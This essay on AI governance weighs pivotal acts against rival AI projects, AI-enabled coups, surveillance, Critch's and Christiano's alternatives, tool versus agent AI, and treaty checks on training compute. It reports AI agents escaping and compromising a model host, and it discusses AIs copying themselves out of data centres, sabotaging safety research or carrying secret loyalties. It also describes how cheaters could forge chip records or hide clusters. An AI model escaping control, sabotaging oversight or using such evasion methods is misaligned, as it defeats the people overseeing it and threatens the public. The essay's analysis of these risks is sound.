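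An attack that falls short of force can still break the rule of *non-intervention*, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that carefully designed sabotage could slow Chinese AI without breaking this rule, though much depends on whether the saboteur intends to dictate China's actions. A pivotal act would be much harder to defend on this ground, because its purpose is to take away other countries' choice to continue developing dangerous AI. *Scenario 17*, from an online guide to cyber law hosted by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, adds a duty to respect other states' sovereignty, although Britain does not accept this as a separate rule for cyberattacks. Using spies would not avoid these rules, because a state is responsible for what its intelligence services do, as *Scenario 03* in the same guide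 explains.

The agency's state might finally plead *necessity*, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act in an emergency. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* sets out the conditions:

- A grave and imminent danger threatens one of the state's essential interests.
- The act is the only way to protect that interest.
- The act does not seriously harm the essential interests of another state or of the international community.
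- The state has not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Human survival is an essential interest, but the other conditions are hard to meet. The Dutch government says the damage must be "imminent and objectively verifiable", and experts still disagree about whether and when superintelligence would cause a disaster. Sanctions or talks might work instead. A state whose own companies had led the race would struggle to show that it had not contributed to the danger. France says that measures taken out of necessity must remain peaceful, which might exclude destroying the chips. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* reports that the UN's legal experts expected the plea of necessity to be available "only rarely", and warns that states could easily abuse it.

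The plea would be most convincing if an AI had already begun copying itself out of a data centre and the local government could not stop it. The danger would then be visible and immediate, and disabling that one data centre might be the only way to end it. International law may therefore leave some room for action in the emergencies Critch describes, but it leaves almost none for a planned campaign against every AI project in the world.

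Domestic criminal law is simpler. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to make it a crime to access computers without permission, damage data or interfere with computer systems. A company's engineers would need permission to enter someone else's machines even if the company meant well. The main US computer crime law exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work, but it does not protect the people who do that work from prosecution in another country if the data centre is there.

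The legal position therefore depends heavily on who disables the data centre.

| Who acts | International law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| A company | The Charter's ban on force applies to states, but the company's government may be responsible if it directed the attack | Probably a crime both at home and in the host country |
| One state's agency | Probably unlawful intervention, and possibly unlawful force | Perhaps exempt at home, but probably a crime in the host country |
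| A coalition | Easier to defend if the host country consented by treaty; otherwise much the same as for one state | Depends on what the treaty and the host country's laws allow |
| The Security Council | Lawful if the Council authorises it under the Charter | Countries may need to change their own laws to carry it out |

### What else the operators could do with it

An AI that can stop every rival AI project could probably also shut down an opposition party's computers or a foreign army's. Arbital calls the temptation to misuse this power *moral hazard*. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, gives the example of an AGI's directors "declaring themselves God-Emperors". This temptation is one reason he would eventually prefer a sovereign AI, though not as the first AGI.

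Anyone overseeing the operators would face the same temptation they do, so Yudkowsky wants both groups to agree before the AI carries out any task. This requirement must also hold in practice. If the overseers could rebuild the system in a month so that it obeyed only them, the operators' veto would delay them by only a month.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines this danger more fully. Someone who seizes power today needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI could remove this check by doing their work. The report describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others trust. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, designing weapons or planning a coup.

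A limited AI built to stop all the others gives its operators this third advantage by design. It also removes rival AI systems that could help other people detect or resist a coup. An ordinary AI company may move towards such a position if it gets far ahead of its competitors, but this plan works only if the operators reach it.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several groups. They also want governments to avoid relying on a single supplier for military AI. For systems used by the US government, *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends strict access controls, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and programmes to catch disloyal staff. Intelligence agencies would test the security of AI infrastructure, and private security companies would try to poison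 advanced models to test the defences.

These measures only partly suit a limited AI. Logs and access controls would make it harder for one employee to misuse the system, and several groups could share control of it. But a rule against helping to overthrow governments might conflict with the AI's main job. If a government ran a banned AI project from its defence ministry, an attack on the project might disable the government too. The AI, or the people approving its orders, would have to judge how much damage was acceptable.

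### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

An authority also needs to find the projects it wants to stop, which raises the question of how much it may watch. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for extreme surveillance. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. The argument goes roughly as follows:

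1. If people keep inventing, they may eventually draw a black ball.
2. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing serious harm, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate.
3. People's motives vary so much that at least a few would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.
4. If a black ball appeared under these conditions, it would very probably devastate civilisation.
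5. To survive it, the world would need much better preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both.

To show what such policing might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and alerts an officer when someone seems to be building a weapon. He does not recommend introducing the tags now, and he acknowledges that the same powers could support a lasting tyranny.

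The argument justifies surveillance only as far as the danger requires. Whether AI requires freedom tags depends on who can build a dangerous system. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it may take only a few. As long as dangerous AI has to be trained in huge data centres, an authority can monitor those and mostly leave people alone. If someone could train one on a single consumer GPU, AI would be much closer to Bostrom's homemade bomb. Some people might come under surveillance before then, because Barnett also suggests tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them to enforce limits on research.

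Critics think this kind of solution could be as dangerous as the problem. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that better surveillance and a world government could make a totalitarian regime last much longer, partly because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with. Another economist, Robin Hanson, argued in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018) that division protects the world because one country's disastrous decision need not ruin the others, whereas a world government would have to avoid such a decision every time.

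These objections do not refute Bostrom's argument, because a real black ball might kill everyone before any tyranny could form. But they mean that an authority cannot justify surveillance just by pointing to a possible catastrophe. It also has to show that the surveillance is less likely to cause one. The surveillance would also make errors. A system that watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each day would raise 80,000 false alarms daily.

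Goertzel hoped that everyone might be able to watch everyone else, and he took David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* to show that this would soon be possible. Turchin similarly suggested that AI police might rely on universal transparency instead of a central authority. Citizens could then watch the police, which would help to expose abuse. But citizens who see an abuse may be unable to stop it, and universal transparency would also reveal the details of dangerous research that the system was supposed to contain.

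### What the public has been asked

Recent American polls show strong support for restricting AI, though the answers depend on the wording. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI either should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and its figure combines the two groups.

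Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Opposition was higher when a question named superintelligence and the companies building it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

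In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten US adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Just under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China.

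None of these reported questions asked whether anyone should build an AI to stop other AIs, so the polls do not show public consent to one. Some answers suggest that people would be wary of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). A limited AI might reduce the danger from AI agents while increasing the danger from humans who use AI. The same poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but that is a much more ordinary use of government power. The polls also covered only Americans, while a limited AI would affect people everywhere.

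### Which conditions would help

A fixed term would partly address the fear of permanent rule. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes expiry dates for AI systems' decision-making authority, along with independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence. An expiry date is stronger if the system automatically stops working unless several parties renew it. But governments often renew temporary powers, and they would have a strong excuse to renew this one.

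Shared keys would make misuse harder. Suppose five governments each hold a key. Each has a 10% chance of going along with a particular misuse and a 20% chance of refusing a justified use, independently of the others. If any three keys can start the system, the chance of misuse is about 0.9%, and the chance that a justified use fails is about 6%. If all five keys are necessary, the chance of misuse falls to one in 100,000, but a justified use fails about 67% of the time. The Security Council's vetoes create much the same problem. Real governments do not decide independently, and three close allies might agree to a misuse almost as easily as one. A majority rule therefore protects best against misuse if the key holders distrust one another, though such governments would also find it hardest to agree to build the system.

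*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a similar division of power for AI in general, with several partly independent bodies that each have their own means of control and watch one another. For a limited AI, one body might hold the keys, another supply the computing power, and a third investigate how the operators use it. This division would work only if each body could withhold its part and the others could not quickly find a substitute.

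Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties, check the logs and confirm that the operators had followed the rules. They could give much better assurance about the operators than about the AI, since current models can often distinguish tests from real use. Auditors would also need enough access to learn how the system worked, which would give them some of the knowledge needed to copy or sabotage it.

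A treaty could answer part of the legal objection if its members agreed beforehand to inspections and to specific emergency measures on their own territory. It could also limit the authority to disabling particular equipment, require compensation for mistakes, and let a court review each action. The more of these conditions a coalition accepted, the less it would need an AI that could overpower everyone, because its members could close their own data centres. Barnett argues that if governments act soon, they can preserve the ability to restrain AI while giving up fairly little, even before they decide whether to use it.

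The members' agreement with one another would not give them the consent of a country that refused to join, even if they had excellent reasons to stop a dangerous project there. In an emergency, they might even have a good plea of necessity.

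## Could many ordinary tools do the work of one decisive system?

If enough states closed their own dangerous data centres, nobody would need an AI that could overpower everyone. Andrew Critch builds on this idea in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. He agrees that humanity has to change course, but he wants many people and institutions to each do part of the work, which he calls a *pivotal process*.

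### Critch's AI immune system

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of non-nuclear devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed and built the emitters and several states installed them under their own laws.

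Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because no laboratory would have to alarm everyone else or hire people willing to attack other companies. He does not predict that humanity will manage it. He asks readers to assume that the immune system would work, because his subject is how people would build it.

A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems sketched a system that would be hard to hack. Many machines would inspect internet traffic, and each could send only a fixed form of alert to a central supervisor. A person would review every alert before an emitter fired. An attacker who took over one of the inspecting machines could send false alerts but could not take over the supervisor. The system could still fail without being hacked, because nobody knows what a rogue AI's traffic looks like.

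Another commenter thought every way of detecting rogue AI had a serious drawback. An imprecise detector will shut down ordinary computers if it is set to fire easily, and miss rogue AIs if it isn't. A precise detector will probably need constant updates as AI changes, and a rogue AI could attack the people who write them. The engineer believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile at a computer in China or Russia.

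### Does the example need a world government?

Yudkowsky asked Critch to say more about "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters". He asked how it would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and suggested that Critch's plan might sound milder only because it was vague.

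Yudkowsky is right about the example, because someone still has to decide which computers the emitters will destroy, even if ten companies share the manufacturing. A network that covers the whole internet also has to cover countries that don't want to take part.

But "dictatorship" is too strong a word. States already inspect factories and seize dangerous goods on their own territory, and each could keep its own emitters under its own courts. The weakness of this arrangement is that a capable state could stay out. Suppose states with 95% of the world's compute take part. If compute doubles and efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier example of a single intervention, then in about 1.7 years the other 5% could do as much work as all the world's compute does today.

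Critch offers no process that would deal with such a state, so Yudkowsky has the stronger argument. But a pivotal act would coerce every country with an AI industry, including those willing to cooperate. Critch is still right about the narrower claim that if both routes lead to the same outcome, the one with more willing participants needs less force and frightens fewer people.

A defender of pivotal acts replied that a route can be less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave a disaster more likely overall. The defender's example was American regulators holding back Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but did much more harm by limiting testing. Similarly, a process that slowed down the most careful laboratory might let a careless one take the lead. The defender estimated that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2–5% chance it would be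 a pivotal process. A critic gave planned pivotal acts the same 2–5%. Neither showed a calculation, and their disagreement seems to come from different expectations about whether AI will advance gradually or in a sudden jump.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests a term both sides could use, an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. It leaves open whether one system or thousands would provide the defense, but makes clear that somebody would still have to build aligned AI capable enough to take part.

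### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from people, and that a policy of not building it would require a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided", because he thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without a single decisive act.

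In his account, aligned AI systems can do alignment research and help demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be. They can also use up "free energy", his term for the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. An unaligned AI that escaped into a world where nobody else used AI could make a fortune on the stock market and take over millions of badly protected computers. It would find far fewer easy gains if thousands of aligned systems were already trading shares and repairing software.

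Competition among AIs protects people only if the unaligned AI is not much more capable than all the others. Christiano expects this to be true for a while, because he expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that before any AI can easily overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have transformed human research. Demonstrations of what AI could do got governments' attention in 2026, but no government has yet stopped the AI race.

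Christiano's case therefore rests mainly on research. He expects AI to become useful for alignment well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. An AI that can double the pace of AI research should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky doubts that people could check the AI's alignment work. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is true in mathematics, where a program can check every line of a proof, but no such program exists for alignment, so people would have to judge most of an AI's proposals themselves.

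Christiano also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds, arguing that states would rightly see a laboratory able to restrict everyone's computers as a threat to their existence. He admits that persuading governments to impose such restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

### Using AI to make AI safer

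Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, turned this idea into a broader strategy in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make the next AI safe, and that AI can then help with the one after it. His strategy is to put enough AI labour into the safety loop that it outpaces or restrains the capability loop.

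Suppose a laboratory could safely handle an AI 20% more capable than its best current system. If capability grows by 10% a month and the level the laboratory can safely handle grows by 5%, the safety margin will be gone in about four months. The laboratory can keep the margin by doubling the pace of safety work or by halving the pace of capability work.

Carlsmith's examples of safety work include alignment research, securing the world's software, watching for rogue AI, developing vaccines and forecasting risks. AI could also help states to negotiate, monitor chips and shut down dangerous projects by cyberattack. The most extreme use is direct military enforcement, which he calls one of the scariest. The strategy allows for force, but most of the improvement would come from many smaller actions, an approach Carlsmith calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

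Small measures can add up to a lot if they block different dangers. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year, and each of ten measures removes a fifth of the risk that the others leave. Together they reduce it to about 1.1%. If all ten block the same fifth of the danger, the risk falls only to 8%. Nearly all of the measures would be vulnerable to an AI that could outwit every defender.

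Carlsmith wants developers to make the most of a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions around it, cannot yet take over. A pause at that stage would achieve more than an earlier one because AI could do much of the safety work. A later pause would mean working with systems that could already disempower humanity. But he concedes that people are right to distrust a plan to race ahead and stop at the last moment, and that practicing restraint early might make it easier later.

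He takes three objections especially seriously. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. An AI that wants power may sabotage safety research while doing its other work well. And any AI capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over. This last objection is close to Yudkowsky's argument that no weak system can perform a pivotal act. It has less force here, because an AI that helps with research does not have to defeat anyone.

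Carlsmith also worries that AI will learn to speed up capability research long before it can help much with safety, and there is some evidence for this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI may strengthen the capability loop first because capability researchers can often measure their progress with a number, such as pretraining loss, while alignment researchers have no agreed score.

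Carlsmith's simplest model follows one developer, with one level of capability and one level it can handle safely. A commenter on his essay pointed out that every developer has its own two levels, and that humanity's survival depends on all the developers. A careful laboratory can publish its safety research, but it cannot make a careless one use it. This problem matters even more when the aim is to stop other developers.

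### Tools for forecasting and negotiation

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends speeding up AI applications that reduce *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people see what is coming. Others would help rivals negotiate and check that a treaty is being kept. A third group would deal with particular dangers, for example by screening orders that someone could use to make a new pandemic virus.

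Even a small speed-up can matter if it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous virus twelve months from now, and a good screening system will be ready in fourteen. Finishing the screening system three months early would make it ready a month before the threat. To speed up such tools, Forethought suggests collecting specialised training data, writing tests that developers can aim for, and persuading people who control compute to use it for this work. It thinks that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be doing this.

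One advantage of useful tools is that a group can often build them without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes wide agreement. But building a tool gives the group no power over anyone else, and a developer can ignore even an excellent forecast. The negotiation tools come closest to restraining others, because they might give a rival reason to act differently.

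In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith explains why ordinary tools might be enough. He argues that the AI race may be closer to a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. The usual comparison is to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example of a stag hunt, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

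To complete the example, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a future it dominates at 100, one its rival dominates at 40, and one that neither dominates at 70. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The country's expected results are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Country rushes** | 50 | 33 |

The country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should hold back if it is more than about 57% sure that the rival will too. A tool that raised the country's confidence from 50% to 60% could therefore change its decision without threatening anyone. Providing that reassurance is a much smaller job than disabling the rival's data centres.

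Whether ordinary tools would be enough depends on what each side believes. Carlsmith notes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may rush ahead no matter what its rival does, and better negotiation will not change that. He also fears that restraint between countries will tend to concentrate power over AI. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a clique gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could also start a race to extort others with credible threats. Yudkowsky's question about who would be in charge also applies to these milder proposals.

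### Tools instead of agents

All these plans require someone to make their AI systems safe. Several writers have suggested doing this by building tool AIs instead of *agents*, which act to bring about a result. Only some of these proposals would restrain anyone else.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A far more general tool could find the best action for some purpose and explain its likely effects without carrying it out, so people could reject a bad plan before acting on it. Such a tool would be safer, but it would not stop a rival from building an agent. Karnofsky hoped that people could use such tools to work out how to build safe agents later.

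In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described general intelligence as a collection of services. One service might translate, another might design engines, and a third might test the designs, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Some services would develop new ones, so technology could improve very quickly without any single agent improving itself. Drexler also argued that a world with highly capable security services need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent that appeared later. The services might keep that agent from taking over, although they would not stop a developer from building it.

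In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. It could speed up research and serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating, before an agent acted, the chance that the action would cause harm. A simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high. This would restrain agents whose owners installed it, but a careless developer could leave it out unless a law required it.

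Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed combining tools with such a law in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the greatest danger in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. Tools with only one or two of these qualities could still provide most of what people want from AI. To keep developers from combining all three, he would cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems.

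Of these four proposals, only Aguirre's would directly restrain other developers, and the restraint would come from governments. The tools make the restraint easier to accept, because countries would not have to give up AI medicine or engineering software, but they don't help enforce the cap.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would soon turn AI tools into agents. Yudkowsky had argued that only a short piece of code separates a planner from an agent, and Gwern explained why people would be so eager to write that code.

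Gwern argues that agents have two advantages over tools. The first is speed. An agent can finish a task of 1,000 two-second steps in about 33 minutes. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step, the approvals add more than eight hours, so a company that requires them will lose customers to one that doesn't. The second is that agents can become more intelligent. A system that chooses which experiments to run, which data to study and how long to think can learn more than one that passively receives data, so even someone who only wants good answers may end up building an agent.

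The market has largely developed as Gwern predicted. By 2026 the leading laboratories were competing over agents that write software and run experiments, and the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months. Training methods also support his second point, because models now learn many of their skills by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not give up on agents, although advocates of tools had warned about this kind of accident. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has imagined "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control.

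Still, people do not always choose the most capable system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a wide range of fields in which organisations still mostly used simple statistical models, decades behind the research frontier, largely because of safety. A tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make buyers cautious where mistakes are serious and visible.

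That caution protects patients better than it would protect the world, because a hospital bears much of the harm from a bad prediction, while an AI laboratory would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a global disaster. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against Karnofsky's hope that developers will choose tools voluntarily. It is weaker against Aguirre's proposal to ban the most dangerous agents, though it suggests that many developers would try to evade the ban. Bengio's guardrail proposal partly avoids the problem because he assumes that people will build agents anyway.

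### Could AIs persuade people to pause?

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026) proposes using more capable AIs instead of avoiding them, by training AI to think well about long-term strategy. Such an AI might realise that neither it nor its makers understand alignment well enough to let AI improve itself. It could then advise a pause and help people arrange it.

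The proposal differs from a plan in which AIs refuse to do capability research. A company would probably treat refusal as a fault and train it away, whereas an AI that gives honest advice is doing what its users asked. But the proposal assumes that AIs at roughly human level are already aligned. Its own caveat is that better strategic skill could help misaligned AIs take over.

One commenter pointed out that many people already understand the danger and lack only the ability to coordinate the world. According to Axios, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If his warning does not stop the race, the same warning from a company's own AI model probably would not either. Another commenter feared that companies would train models to understate the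 risk.

AI advice could help if rival countries each consulted a system they trusted and got the same answer. In the stag hunt above, each country would then have better grounds for expecting the other to hold back. But neither China nor the United States has much reason to trust the other's model when it advises slowing down. Both countries would first need to be able to inspect the systems, and making that possible is harder than building systems that give good advice.

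### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences rather than rely on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They call *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. For instance, a hospital that keeps offline backups can go on treating patients after a cyberattack, whoever launched it and whatever AI they used.

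This view challenges the usual assumption among defenders of limited AI that one missed project could mean disaster. The detection system in the earlier example misses one dangerous project every ten years, or five over fifty years. If each had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 97%. If resilience cut the chance for each project to 5%, the overall chance would fall to about 23%. People would still want to find dangerous projects, but they would no longer need a system that caught every one.

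It is less clear that resilience would help as much against a superintelligence. Kapoor and his co-authors think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will invalidate any estimate of what AI cannot do. Backups and vaccines protect against attacks that somebody has imagined. They are a good defence against criminals with AI, and probably against a rogue AI not much more capable than its opponents, but nobody has shown that they would work against one far beyond human ability.

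Resilience has a practical advantage over most plans to stop other developers, because a country can protect its own hospitals and power stations without its rivals' agreement. But Carlsmith notes that better cybersecurity would also make it harder for states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

Governments have still been slow to invest in resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that resilience depends on getting better at normal policymaking, and blames the delay partly on rigidity in the US federal government. Politicians also find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large.

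## How could narrow AI help to check an agreed limit on AI development?

In the stag hunt described earlier, a country does best to hold back only if it is more than about 57% sure that its rival will too. An agreement to limit AI therefore needs *verification*, or evidence that each party is keeping to the rules. Much of the work of gathering this evidence is sorting through more records than people could read, and narrow AI can help with that. The AI would pick out suspicious buildings or computing jobs and people would decide what to do about them, so it would not have to overpower anyone.

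### What a treaty would limit

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would mainly limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
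| Training a new model | Needs approval above 10²² operations; banned above 10²⁴ |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Owning AI chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Research | No work that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train |

The ban starts slightly below the scale of strong 2025 models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because developers get more out of the same computing every year. The second reason is also why the draft restricts research, since better methods would force inspectors to watch smaller and smaller sites.

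The limit on chips helps to enforce the limit on training. At half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat who wanted to break the ban at 10²⁴ within a month would need about 390 H100s. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government, would take about 13,000 H100s three months. The cheat would have to hide the chips, their electricity and cooling, and the people who work on them.

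Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Any training run above the lower limit would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If a country had credible evidence of cheating elsewhere, it could ask for a *challenge inspection*, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 of these a year.

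Enforcement would begin with a request that the suspected country explain itself within five days. The treaty's executive council could then demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. The last resort would be sabotage or military force.

The draft has a serious gap in its rules for challenge inspections. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to order an inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and could also block any penalty for doing so. The other country would still have its own intelligence and all the data from routine monitoring, and it would surely treat a refusal as suspicious, but it could then only act alone, including by force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, has a better rule, under which an inspection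 goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

### Six layers of checks

Someone breaking the limit could run forbidden training in a secret data centre, or in a declared one while disguising it as something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks meant to detect both. The layers are largely independent, and the researchers think each might eventually be enough on its own.

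| Layer | What it could catch | How it could fail | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | A hidden flaw lets the owner forge the chip's records | Basic versions are common, but not ones that could resist a state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The owner tampers with the taps or disguises the traffic | Needs new devices and analysis methods |
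| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the owner has not accounted for | The owner makes forbidden work look like permitted work | Early experiments |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret sites, banned research and false declarations | The project is small and its staff are loyal or afraid | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not match | People lie well | Could start soon |
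| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and messages | Agencies miss things, and other countries may not believe them | Already in use |

Several of these layers depend on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each facility and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

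Chips might also report their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could have another computer answer in the chip's place. MIRI expects that it will take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a state, and in November 2025 it knew of no significant recent progress. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to visit or live near the data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can often make up for missing technology.

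The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but they work best against large projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. With ten people, it is only 18%. As AI takes over more of the work of building AI, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will probably become a weaker check when countries need it most.

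### Finding hidden data centres

Image-recognition software could compare monthly satellite images of a country and flag new buildings with unusually large cooling systems or power lines. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because they are easier to fool. An image can show that a building needs a lot of cooling, but not what the computers inside are doing.

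Large clusters are much easier to check than small ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and an earlier estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above that power level. The estimate is probably too low, but inspectors could visit even a few thousand sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws only about one megawatt, similar to a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The 390 chips that could be used to break MIRI's ban in a month would draw about 0.4 megawatts, and there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

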